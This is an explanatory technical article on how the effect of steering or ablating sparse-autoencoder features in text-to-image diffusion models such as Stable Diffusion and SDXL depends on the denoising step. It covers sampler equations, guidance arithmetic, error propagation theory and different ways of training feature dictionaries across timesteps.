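# How the effect of a feature intervention in a diffusion model depends on the denoising step

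## Background: denoising steps, features and interventions

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Each removal is a denoising step, and a run has from one to about fifty steps. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion work this way, guided by a written prompt. To study what happens inside these networks, researchers split the internal activity into features, which are directions that ideally correspond to something a person can name, such as a dog, a beach or a painted look. To check whether a name fits, they turn the feature up or down while the model is making an image and look at what changes.

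The effect of intervening on a feature depends on the denoising step. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) took a feature that responds to cartoon-like pictures and turned it up at different points in a run of Stable Diffusion v1.4. Near the start, this rearranged the scene without reliably making it look like a cartoon. In the middle, the scene kept its layout and took on the cartoon style. Near the end, little changed except small details of texture. A researcher who intervened only in the early steps might reasonably have called it a layout feature, or might have discarded it as inert after trying only the last steps.

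### From noise to image

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. To train the network, they take a clean image $x_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion that depends on a whole number $t$, the timestep, which runs from 1 to 1000:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the lowest timestep to almost 0 at the highest, so the input at a high timestep is nearly all noise. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, the clean image has a weight in the mixture of about 0.81 at timestep 200, 0.28 at timestep 500 and 0.006 at timestep 1000. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$. It uses the same weights at all thousand timesteps, which is why it makes sense to look for a feature in the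 same layer at different points of a run.

Generation goes the other way. The sampler draws pure noise, treats it as $x_t$ at the highest timestep, and asks the network for its noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$. Rearranging the mixing formula then gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The sampler does not stop there, since an estimate made from nearly pure noise is poor. It mixes the estimate with the predicted noise again, this time in the proportions of a lower timestep $s$:

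$$x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

That update is one denoising step. The sampler repeats it until almost no noise remains. (Some networks predict the clean image instead of the noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the two as mathematically equivalent, because the mixing formula converts either into the other.)

*Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) introduced this version of the update, which is deterministic, whereas the sampler of Ho and colleagues adds a little new noise at every step. Determinism is convenient for experiments on features because the same starting noise and prompt always give the same image, so any difference between a run with an intervention and a run without one comes from the intervention.

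Song and colleagues also showed that a network trained on a thousand timesteps can generate samples using only a subset of them, and they report good samples 10 to 50 times faster. A run can therefore have 50 denoising steps while its timesteps still go up to nearly 1000.

In Stable Diffusion, the $x$ in these formulas is a latent, a compressed representation of the image, and a separate decoder turns the final latent into pixels. Each step's output is the next step's input, so a change made at one step passes into the noisy latent and then into every later prediction.

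### Inside the network

The noise-predicting network in Stable Diffusion and its larger successor SDXL is a U-Net. Its layers shrink the input to a coarse grid (the bottleneck) and then expand it again, while skip connections carry information directly from the shrinking half to the expanding half. The text prompt enters through transformer blocks, which are groups of layers at several places in the network. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, count eleven of these blocks in SDXL and study the four with the most visible influence: down.2.1 on the way down, mid.0 at the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 on the way up. Researchers usually read and change the update a block makes, meaning its output minus its input. In these four blocks, the update is a vector of 1,280 numbers at each position of a small grid, so a feature has a location in the picture as well as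 a strength. Newer systems such as FLUX replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a stack of transformer layers that keeps the same resolution throughout, but the sampling loop has the same structure.

Most text-to-image runs also use classifier-free guidance. At each step the network runs twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, write it as

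$$\epsilon_{\text{cfg}} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

and set the guidance scale $w$ to 7.5, as Tinaz and colleagues also do.

With guidance, the effect of an intervention depends on which of the two passes the experimenter changes. Suppose for simplicity that adding a feature shifts the network's prediction by the same amount $\delta$ in either pass. Adding it in both passes shifts the guided prediction by only $\delta$, since the bracketed difference cancels. Adding it only in the prompted pass gives $w\delta$, or $7.5\delta$. Adding it in the prompted pass and subtracting it in the other gives $(2w-1)\delta$, or $14\delta$. Surkov and colleagues' results in SDXL fit this arithmetic. A "tiger texture" feature added to both passes left no visible tiger texture even at double strength, while adding it to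 the prompted pass alone worked, and the add-and-subtract version worked best. Two experiments with the same nominal strength can thus differ in effect by an order of magnitude even at the same denoising step.

Developers train distilled models to imitate a many-step model in very few steps. SDXL Turbo, the distilled version of SDXL, needs one to four steps, and by default it doesn't use classifier-free guidance. A one-step run has no early or late steps, so finding and testing a feature in one can't show how the effect of an intervention depends on the step.

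### Three ways of counting time

Papers on diffusion features are hard to compare because they number the denoising steps differently. Tinaz and colleagues use a continuous time that falls from $t=1$ for pure noise to $t=0$ for the finished image, with stage boundaries at 0.6 and 0.2. Yeung and colleagues use the integer timesteps that the network receives, and read activations at timesteps 981, 801, 601, 401, 201 and 1 of a 50-step run. The run begins at 981 because, as *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) points out, a sampler that skips timesteps does not always start from the highest one. Surkov and colleagues number the updates, from 0 to 25 in their SDXL experiments, so their numbers rise during the run while those in the other two papers fall.

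| Stage | Continuous time | Timestep | Step in a 25-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (near pure noise) | 1.0 to 0.6 | 981 to about 600 | 0 to 10 |
| Middle | 0.6 to 0.2 | about 600 to 200 | 10 to 20 |
| Late (near the finished image) | 0.2 to 0 | about 200 to 1 | 20 to 25 |

In a 50-step run, the three stages take up 20, 20 and 10 steps. The conversion assumes that the sampler spaces its timesteps evenly. It matches positions in the run rather than amounts of noise, so two models with different noise schedules can have quite different noise levels at the same row of the table. In a four-step run of a distilled model, a single update can cross a whole stage.

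Terminology also varies between papers. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) uses "denoising time" for the continuous axis, "timestep" for the number the network receives, and "denoising step" for one update of the sampler. Yeung and colleagues use the terms more loosely. They call the values 981, 801 and so on denoising steps and also number their six sampled points from 0 to 5, so a prompt change "at timestep 2" in their experiments happens at 601. Because timestep values fall during sampling, a "high timestep" is early and a "late timestep" has a low value, which is easy to get backwards.

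### Features as entries in a dictionary

The activation of a block at one position is a list of numbers, and single entries of that list rarely mean anything. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the form that Tinaz and colleagues use, an encoder turns the activation $a$ into a long list of strengths $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

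$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b))\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ so that $\hat a$ is close to $a$. Each column $f_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is present at a given position and step. The dictionaries hold 5,120 features for activations of 1,280 numbers, and $k$ is 10 or 20, so more than 99% of the features are exactly zero at any position.

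An SAE is trained without labels for its features. Researchers label each feature afterwards by looking at the images or image regions in which it is strong.

The meaning of "the same feature at another step" depends on how the dictionary was trained. Tinaz and colleagues train a separate SAE for each timestep they study. For the cartoon feature, they started from an entry in the mid-run dictionary and chose the entry with the most similar label in each of the others, so the direction they added may have differed between stages. Surkov and colleagues train on one-step runs of SDXL Turbo and use the same dictionary on longer runs. Lei and Yao train one dictionary for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL, with a timestep-dependent correction in the encoder. An experimenter can apply one fixed direction at different steps only if the dictionary is shared across them.

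### Steering and ablation

Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation during generation:

$$a' = a + \beta f_i$$

The experimenter picks the strength $\beta$, the positions it applies to (the whole grid for a style, a region for an object), and the step window, the consecutive denoising steps during which the addition is active. The dose is the strength per step summed over the window. In practice $\beta$ often varies. Tinaz and colleagues, for example, scale it at each position by the overall size of the SAE code there, so that one setting works across different features.

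Ablation removes the feature's own contribution:

$$a' = a - z_i f_i$$

Surkov and colleagues treat this as a special case of a more general edit, $a' = a + \beta z_i f_i$, in which the change is proportional to how active the feature already is. Setting $\beta = -1$ ablates the feature, and they also use values as high as 6 and as low as $-6$. To erase concepts such as nudity from generated images, Lei and Yao subtract a weighted sum of this kind over ten features, multiplied by 5 or 10. For the top-ranked features, this goes well past removal and pushes the activation in the opposite direction, although a cap limits the size of the change at each step. All these edits act directly on the original activation. Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction would also discard everything the SAE fails to capture, which would itself change the image.

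If a feature is inactive at some step ($z_i = 0$), ablation subtracts zero and the run continues exactly as before, but steering still adds $\beta f_i$ and may well alter the image. With TopK, any given feature is usually inactive at any given position, because TopK sets all but a handful of strengths to exactly zero.

If ablating a feature changes nothing, the feature may have been absent at those steps, or it may have been present and made no difference. Telling these cases apart requires a record of $z_i$ over the step window. Successful steering shows that pushing the network along $f_i$ at that step changes the image, but the network may never use that direction there on its own. The experimenter sets the size of a steering intervention, while the size of an ablation is the sum of the feature's existing strengths.

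Setting a feature to zero is easy to confuse with steering. When Tinaz and colleagues confine an object to one quadrant of the image, they describe the edit outside that quadrant as setting the object's features to zero. But their formula for the edit on activations subtracts a fixed unit of each feature's direction, whatever the feature's strength. This is steering with a negative sign, and it changes the activations even where the feature is inactive.

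### Measuring the effect

Most of the evidence on timing comes down to four measures.

CLIP similarity tracks how close images and texts are in meaning. The CLIP network maps them to vectors in a shared space, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Tinaz and colleagues compare the generated image with the average vector of the words attached to a feature, before and after the intervention. They count the edit as a success if the similarity increases at all, which is a lenient criterion.

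LPIPS measures the distance between two images by how differently they activate an image-recognition network. It is 0 for identical images and grows with visible change, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. A high LPIPS after adding the cartoon feature could come from a strongly cartoonish version of the same scene or from a different scene. Researchers therefore use it alongside CLIP similarity. Surkov and colleagues, for example, examine how close an edit brings the image to a target prompt for a given LPIPS distance from the original.

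Intersection over union is the area two image regions share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Tinaz and colleagues use it to label features. For example, they attach the word "dog" to a feature if the area where it is active and the area covered by dogs in generated images have a score above 0.5. They also use it to score predictions of where objects will end up.

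Explained variance belongs to the SAE and not to the image. It is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert a-\bar a\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation. Lei and Yao report the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained, at 0.400 averaged over their four blocks, so their dictionary captures about 60%. For the bottleneck block of Stable Diffusion v1.4, with $k$ at 20 and the prompt present, Tinaz and colleagues report 63% at the first step and 57% in the middle of the run and at its end. A good third of the activity lies outside these dictionaries, then, and ablating every feature for "cartoon" would not necessarily remove everything in the network that makes a picture look like one.

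### Two questions

In the cartoon case, adding a feature rearranges the scene at one point of the run but only adjusts its texture at another. This must be partly because the network receives a different mixture of image and noise at every step of the sampling loop, and partly because the features themselves change during the run.

It also raises the question of what a validation claim must specify about the steps at which it was tested. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that interpreting a feature does not establish whether it can control generation. A validation claim is meant to close that gap by supporting a statement about a feature's meaning or effect with an intervention. But every intervention happens in some step window, and the cartoon feature would have passed or failed depending on the window.

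## Theory: why the same change has different effects at different steps

A feature intervention changes an activation, but the experimenter judges it by the finished image. The change first passes through the network's remaining layers, then one sampler update, then all the remaining updates. In the appendix to *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao work out how these stages affect a small change. Their argument holds for any direction in a block's activations, so it doesn't depend on their dictionary.

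### From a feature direction to the final image

The formulas are simpler after a change of units. Dividing the noisy latent $x_t$ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ turns it into the clean image plus noise of standard deviation

$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This is the noise level. With the schedule of Ho and colleagues, it falls from about 157 at timestep 1000 to 0.01 at timestep 1. In the new units, and with $k$ numbering the denoising steps, the deterministic update becomes

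$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \kappa_k\,\hat\epsilon_k, \qquad \kappa_k = \sigma_{k+1}-\sigma_k$$

where $\hat\epsilon_k$ is the noise prediction that the sampler uses, after any guidance. (Lei and Yao define $\kappa$ in continuous time for a general schedule. This is its counterpart for a single step.)

Suppose the experimenter adds $\beta f$ to the output of one block at step $k$. The remaining layers turn this into a change in the noise prediction. For small $\beta$, that change is $\beta J_k f$, where $J_k$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the prediction with respect to the block's output. The sampler multiplies this change by $\kappa_k$, so the latent moves by $\kappa_k\beta J_k f$, which is called the local effect.

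The next step then starts from a shifted latent. Let $A_j$ be the Jacobian of update $j$, which gives the change in its output for a small change in its input. Step $k+1$ multiplies the shift by $A_{k+1}$, the following step multiplies the result by $A_{k+2}$, and so on to the end of the run. The product of all these matrices is the transition matrix $\Phi$. Summing over the step window gives the final effect:

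$$\Delta x_{\text{final}} \approx \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{window}} \Phi_{N,k+1}\;\kappa_k\,J_k\,\beta_k f, \qquad \Phi_{N,k+1} = A_{N-1}\cdots A_{k+1}$$

| Factor | What it does | Does it depend on the denoising step? |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | Sets the direction of the change | Not if the dictionary is shared across steps |
| $\beta_k$ | Sets the strength | Only if the experimenter varies it |
| $J_k$ | Turns a change in the activation into a change in the noise prediction | Yes, and on the block, prompt, guidance and current latent |
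| $\kappa_k$ | Turns a change in the prediction into a shift of the latent | Yes, through the noise schedule alone |
| $\Phi_{N,k+1}$ | Carries the shift through the remaining steps | Yes, and on the prompt and the path of the latent |

A shared dictionary therefore provides the same direction at every step, but the formula does not guarantee that the direction has the same effect each time. Lei and Yao also make this distinction. They include a constant for each block because they divide the block's activations by their typical size before training the SAE.

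The schedule factor varies enormously. In a 50-step run with Ho and colleagues' schedule, the noise level drops by about 23 in the first step and by less than 0.1 in each of the last ten. That doesn't make the first step hundreds of times more influential, because $\Phi$ shrinks early shifts. Differentiating the update shows how:

$$A_k = \frac{\sigma_{k+1}}{\sigma_k}\,I + \left(1-\frac{\sigma_{k+1}}{\sigma_k}\right)\frac{\partial \hat x_0}{\partial x_k}$$

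The first term shrinks every shift in proportion to the fall in noise. The second adds back the part of the shift that appears in the clean estimate $\hat x_0$. A shift therefore fades if it resembles noise, but survives or even grows if it resembles image content. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) derives the same split in continuous time, as a uniform contraction opposed by a selective amplification.

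When steering has no visible effect at some step, the formula has several possible explanations. The later layers may barely respond to the direction at that step, so that $J_k f$ is close to zero. The noise level may fall too little in that step for a changed prediction to matter. Or the latent may shift, and the remaining steps may undo the shift. The final image looks the same in each case, but only the first would be evidence against the feature having a role in the network at that step.

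### How far the linear formula holds

The formula is a first-order approximation, so it predicts that doubling the intervention's strength doubles its effect. For a change of finite size, the correct $J_k$ is the average of the Jacobian along the line from the original activation to the steered one. Lei and Yao give this average and note that the approximation's error depends on how much the Jacobian varies along that line. Steering is often strong enough for this error to matter, and the cap on their erasure edits allows an average relative perturbation of 0.2 at each step. The derivation also assumes that the intervention varies smoothly with the latent. Adding a fixed direction does, but ablation depends on the SAE's feature strengths, which jump whenever TopK swaps one feature for another.

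Lei and Yao derive $J$ and $\Phi$ without measuring them. In *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the same product of Jacobians and test it on several image generators trained on ImageNet. They divided a 128-step run into eight windows and added a cosine pattern to the sampler's update in one window at a time. The patterns ranged from a constant shift of the whole image to fine stripes.

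In two of the three models, finer patterns had their largest effect in later windows. In ADM, a pixel-space U-Net, the constant pattern had its largest effect in the first window and a fine pattern in the fourth. In DiT, a latent diffusion transformer, these were the third and fifth windows. In JiT-B, a transformer that works directly on pixels, every pattern had its largest effect in the first window. The pushes compared had equal "path cost", which measures a push against the random noise that the sampler itself adds. The same path cost allows a larger push at noisier steps, so these results do not show what would happen if the push were equally strong at every step.

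In DiT, Guo and colleagues also compared the linear prediction with the measured change on the same 32 runs. At the strength they used, the two peaked in the same windows, but the measured peaks were only 37%, 48% and 88% of the predicted ones for the three patterns they tried.

Guo and colleagues also tested it on errors that arise in practice. To save computation, some samplers reuse an old noise prediction for several steps. They did this for seven steps at a time, in each of eight windows of a 64-step run, and ranked the windows by the damage to the final image. When they carried the errors forward with the transition matrices, the predicted damage had rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 with the observed damage. The size of the errors where they entered predicted the damage much less well in three models, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.50. In ADM the correlation was −0.90, so the windows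 with the largest local errors tended to do the least harm.

The shifts from different steps add as vectors, so they can reinforce each other or cancel. Guo and colleagues construct a small Gaussian example in which two sequences of pushes have the same total magnitude, but one leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. The dose of an intervention adds up only strengths, so it would not capture this difference. All these pushes go straight into the sampler's update, so the experiments test $\Phi$ but not $J_k$, the part of the chain that is specific to a feature inside the network.

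### Coarse and fine structure

A case with an exact solution shows how the schedule and the later steps can favour coarse structure at one time and fine structure at another. Take a single component of an image, such as its overall brightness or the contrast of a fine stripe pattern. Suppose that across the data it has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The best possible noise prediction is then $\sigma x/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, and a shift made at noise level $\sigma$ reaches the final image multiplied by

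$$\Phi = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, give this factor in the original units. Now add a constant $d$ to the predicted noise while the noise level falls from $\sigma_a$ to $\sigma_b$. With very small steps, the sum becomes an integral, and the final value moves by

$$|\Delta x_{\text{final}}| = d\,s\left[\operatorname{asinh}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_a}{s}\right)-\operatorname{asinh}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_b}{s}\right)\right]$$

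| Component | Push from noise level 10 to 1 | Push from noise level 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse, $s=1$ | $2.12d$ | $0.88d$ |
| Fine, $s=0.05$ | $0.115d$ | $0.184d$ |

The earlier push moves the coarse component 2.4 times as far as the later push does, but the later push moves the fine component 1.6 times as far as the earlier one does.

This is only an illustration, and it depends on how one counts. The first window covers nine units of noise level and the second covers one, so per unit of noise level the later push is stronger for both components. Samplers do not take equal steps in noise level, though. With Ho and colleagues' schedule, the first window runs from about timestep 675 to 257 and takes 21 steps of a 50-step run, while the second takes 13. Per denoising step, the coarse component moves by about $0.10d$ in the first window and $0.07d$ in the second, and the fine one by $0.006d$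 and $0.014d$. The contrast therefore survives for an experimenter who applies the same push at every step. (On that schedule, most of the first window falls in the middle stage of the run, so "earlier" here does not mean close to pure noise.)

Whether the coarse or the fine component moves more also depends on the unit of measurement. The early push moves the coarse component by 2.12 of its own standard deviations and the fine one by 2.30, so the fine component moves slightly more relative to its natural variation. Guo and colleagues found a larger relative difference in JiT-B. A push in the first window shifted the constant pattern by 3.31 units and a fine one by only 0.38, but those shifts were 2.6% and 9.9% of the patterns' usual variation. In ADM, the constant pattern moved more by both measures.

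The values $s=1$ and $s=0.05$ stand for low and high spatial frequencies. *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022) explains that the power of natural images is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency. Amplitude is therefore roughly inversely proportional to frequency, and the component with $s=0.05$ corresponds to detail twenty times finer than the one with $s=1$. Gaussian noise has the same power at all frequencies, so as it grows, it hides the finest detail first and the broad layout last. Generation recovers them in the opposite order.

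Most text-to-image models work on latents, and *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) reports a similar decay in the latents of modern image and video models. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) measures how much of each frequency band's final content is already present in the clean estimate at each timestep, and finds that low frequencies settle first.

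In Wang and Vastola's solution, a component appears in the clean estimate around when the noise level falls to the component's standard deviation, so components appear in order of decreasing variation. They tested the Gaussian theory on trained models of handwritten digits, small photographs and faces, computing its predictions from only the mean and covariance of the training images. It predicted the early part of the run well. For the digits and small photographs, they could replace the first 40% of the steps with the formula and hardly change the result, but for high-resolution faces, replacing more than 20% caused visible distortions. For the small photographs, the predicted and actual paths diverged strongly after about 20 steps. Wang and Vastola take this as the point where a single Gaussian stops describing the data adequately.

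If images never vary in a direction, then $s=0$ and $\Phi=0$, so the remaining steps completely remove a shift in that direction. Consistent with this, Wang and Vastola found that in Stable Diffusion, shifts along the main directions of the model's own estimates of the clean image changed the image more effectively than random shifts.

This theory leaves out $J_k$. The worked example assumes that a feature pushes the noise prediction by the same $d$ at every step and at every scale, but a real feature may act on layout at one step and on edges at another, or lose its effect entirely. A concept such as "cartoon" also spans more than one spatial frequency, because it involves both broad areas of flat colour and sharp outlines.

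### Committing to one outcome

Gaussian data has no separate groups of images, and a small push during sampling always has a proportional effect. Real images fall into distinct groups. The simplest example has only two possible images, $+1$ and $-1$, with equal probability. At noise level $\sigma$, the best estimate of the clean image from a noisy value $x$ is $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$, and its sensitivity to $x$ is the derivative of that function.

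| Noise level | Clean estimate at $x=1$ | Sensitivity at $x=1$ | Sensitivity at $x=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.235 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 4 |

When a run has reached $x=1$ at noise level 0.5, increasing $x$ to 1.1 hardly changes the clean estimate. If the next step halves the noise level, it also roughly halves the 0.1 difference, and later steps remove the rest by the end of the run.

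They do this only because the sample is already on course for $+1$. A sample at $x=0$ could still end at either $+1$ or $-1$, and it becomes more sensitive as the noise falls. At noise level 0.5, a step that halves the noise multiplies a small nudge to this sample by 2.5. So being at a late step doesn't by itself make a run resistant to intervention.

*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) analyses the same pair of data points. Early in a run, the midpoint between them is stable. At a critical time it becomes unstable, and two stable paths branch off, one towards each data point. Well after that, a sample that fluctuates away from a path returns to the nearest one. *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025) extends the analysis to many data points, where the branches form a decision tree and each split roughly separates one set of images from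 another.

The linear formula also fails for large pushes in the two-point case. With the deterministic sampler, a push changes the final value only if it carries $x$ across zero. For a committed sample, the formula correctly predicts that a small push has no effect, but it predicts the same for a push large enough to flip the outcome. It would therefore underestimate the effect of strong pushes here, although it overestimated their effect in DiT.

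### Critical windows

A run that generates an animal has to settle both the kind of animal and its colour. In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) prove when such choices happen for a broad class of data, which they treat as a mixture of sub-populations. In their thought experiment, one adds noise to an image of a brown cat for a time $t$, then runs an ideal denoiser back to a clean image. With very little noise, the brown cat returns, while with a great deal, the result is a random image from the whole dataset. In between there may be a range of times, called the critical window, for which the result is a random cat of any colour.

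The bounds on the window use total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The lower bound, $T_{\text{lower}}$, is the first time at which the distributions of noisy brown cats and noisy cats in general are within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. The upper bound, $T_{\text{upper}}$, is the last time at which every sub-population of cats is at least $1-\varepsilon^2/2$ away from every sub-population of other things. Li and Chen show that for any $t$ between these bounds, the distribution of results differs from the distribution of cats by at most $\varepsilon$ times a factor that depends on the mixture.

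The proof has two parts. Above $T_{\text{lower}}$, the noise has hidden the cats' colour, so starting the process from brown cats rather than all cats makes almost no difference. Below $T_{\text{upper}}$, a noisy cat is still so different from the other sub-populations that they have almost no influence on the denoiser's prediction, and the run proceeds nearly as if the data contained only cats.

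For a mixture of Gaussians of equal width, both bounds depend on the logarithm of the distances between the centres of the sub-populations. If the centres for cats are ten times as far from all other centres as from one another, the window lasts about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ units of time, ignoring constants, where the signal shrinks by a factor of $e$ in each unit. With clusters inside clusters, the theorem gives a sequence of these times, and the denoising process determines broad categories before narrow ones.

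Li and Chen assume a perfect denoiser, continuous time and sub-populations that each have a single, well-behaved peak. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) removes the assumptions about the distribution, tightens the bounds and extends the theory to language models. Li and Chen's evidence from real text-to-image models comes from experiments on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which used CLIP to classify the attributes of each image. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

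The theorem suggests that steering a "cat" feature should no longer change the kind of animal once the noise falls below $T_{\text{upper}}$. It doesn't prove this, because the thought experiment adds random noise, while steering pushes in one chosen direction, often for many steps, and could move a sample much further. A "feature" in this theory is also a sub-population of images, not a direction in a network's activations. Li and Chen analyse a case in which the centre of each sub-population is a sum of a few dictionary vectors, and the window depends on how many of those vectors differ. This closely resembles an SAE, but the vectors are in image space. The theory doesn't show that an internal direction that is active for cats should push the prediction towards cats, during the window or at any other time.

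### Phase transitions in hierarchical data

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) ran the noise-and-denoise experiment on ImageNet photographs in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, using a model that receives no class label. They passed the original and regenerated images through an image classifier and compared its internal activity layer by layer. Similarity in the last layer, which encodes the class, dropped sharply when they added noise for about half of the schedule. Similarity in the first layers, which respond to local detail, declined gradually. With more noise than this, the order reversed and the first layers became the most similar. In one example, a leopard became a wolf with much the same eyes, nose and ears.

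The explanation uses an artificial language in place of images. A class label expands into a short string of symbols, each of those symbols expands into another string, and so on down a tree. The rules permit only some strings, so an ideal denoiser can repair a corrupted symbol from its neighbours. Whether these repairs stop errors from building up on the way up the tree depends on the number of symbols in each string multiplied by the fraction of strings that the rules permit. If the product is below 1, the denoiser can recover the class up to a threshold amount of noise, beyond which the probability of recovering it falls to chance. The drop becomes sharper as the tree gets deeper. In the main simulation, each symbol expands into two and the rules permit a quarter of all pairs, so the product is 0.5. The probability of recovering symbols near the bottom of the tree has no such threshold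 and changes smoothly with the noise.

If the same holds for interventions, a feature for the class of an object would lose its effect abruptly at some step, while a feature for a local part would lose its effect gradually. The finding also complicates the coarse-to-fine account. Ho and colleagues observed that only large-scale features survive a large amount of noise, but Sclocchi and colleagues explicitly disagree, because details could outlast the class in their experiments. This is compatible with the argument from image spectra, since a low-level part such as an eye or a paw can cover many pixels and so include low frequencies. But it means that details are not settled only in the late steps. Even if late steering changes only texture, early steering may change texture too.

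These predictions depend on the data model. Sclocchi and colleagues report that Gaussian mixtures cannot reproduce their main observations. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) adds that in hierarchical data, the length scale over which changes are correlated grows at the transition, whereas work on mixtures, including Li and Chen's, shows no such growth.

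The theory also describes an ideal denoiser, which is given all the rules of the language and computes its answer by passing messages up the tree and back down. Sclocchi and colleagues note that a U-Net has a similar form, with a shrinking half and an expanding half joined by skip connections. Later work that they cite shows that a U-Net can approximate the procedure, but they leave open whether trained U-Nets do so. Even if they do, the theory does not identify which directions in a block's activations would carry the messages for a given level of the tree, or at which steps changing the activations along one of those directions would alter the image.

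## Observation: how features change during denoising

Researchers find out which features are present at each step by recording a block's activations during a run without intervening. The results depend partly on how they trained the dictionary, because the training determines what can count as the same feature at different steps.

### What counts as the same feature

Suppose a network represents "dog" with one direction at the first step and gradually shifts to a very different direction by the last. Three kinds of dictionary could fit these activations but describe them differently. With a separate dictionary for each step, a researcher would find two unrelated entries, both labelled "dog". With one dictionary for all steps, the researcher would see one feature fade while another grew, as if one concept had replaced another. A dictionary whose entries are whole trajectories could have a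 single "dog" feature with a direction that changes during the run.

Tinaz and colleagues train separate SAEs at the first, middle and last step, for three blocks and for the passes with and without the prompt. To match features across steps by label, they give each feature the average Word2Vec vector of the words attached to it (Word2Vec gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts) and pick the feature with the closest vector at the other step. Two features with the same label may still play different roles in the network. The cartoon feature is number 1722 in all three dictionaries, while the beach and painting features have different numbers in each. Separately trained dictionaries are numbered arbitrarily, so the repeated number may only be a result of starting training from the same random values.

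Surkov and colleagues avoid matching by reusing their one-step dictionary at every step. On 100 generated images, its explained variance stayed high throughout four-step runs of SDXL Turbo and longer runs of SDXL, which it had never been trained on. Its directions can therefore still describe most of the activity at later steps. This does not show that each direction keeps its meaning, because the SAE can combine up to 160 directions to rebuild a vector of 1,280 numbers.

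A third approach tells the SAE which timestep it is looking at. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, apply it to PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion transformer. They train one SAE per layer for all timesteps, and before encoding an activation they rescale and shift it by amounts that depend on the timestep:

$$a_{\text{mod}} = a\,(1+\text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t$$

They made this adjustment because activations have very different distributions when the input is mostly noise and when it is mostly image. It made training much faster but improved the result only modestly. Averaged over 28 layers, the reconstruction error on new data fell from 0.0123 to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction rose from 0.935 to 0.944. Huang and colleagues describe extracting activations from real images with added noise, so the activations do not follow one image through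 a denoising run. They also report that a separate analysis of individual timesteps supports a coarse-to-fine order of generation.

Lei and Yao use one dictionary for four blocks and all 50 steps. Just before TopK selects the 20 strongest features, their encoder adds a learned offset to each feature's strength. The offset depends on the timestep, with a smaller correction for each combination of block and timestep. This makes a feature's time course harder to interpret, because the feature can enter or leave the top 20 when its offset changes, even if the activation stays the same.

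The last design, from Yeung and colleagues, treats the activations at one position over a whole run as a single object.

| Design | Model | What "the same feature at another step" means |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE per step (Tinaz and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | A different entry with a similar label |
| One-step SAE, reused (Surkov and colleagues) | SDXL Turbo and SDXL | The same direction, with the same encoder |
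| SAE conditioned on the timestep (Huang and colleagues) | PixArt-α | The same entry, after an adjustment that depends on the timestep |
| SAE shared across blocks and steps (Lei and Yao) | SDXL | The same direction, with an encoder that varies by block and timestep |
| SAE on whole trajectories (Yeung and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Another point on one trajectory, where the direction may differ |

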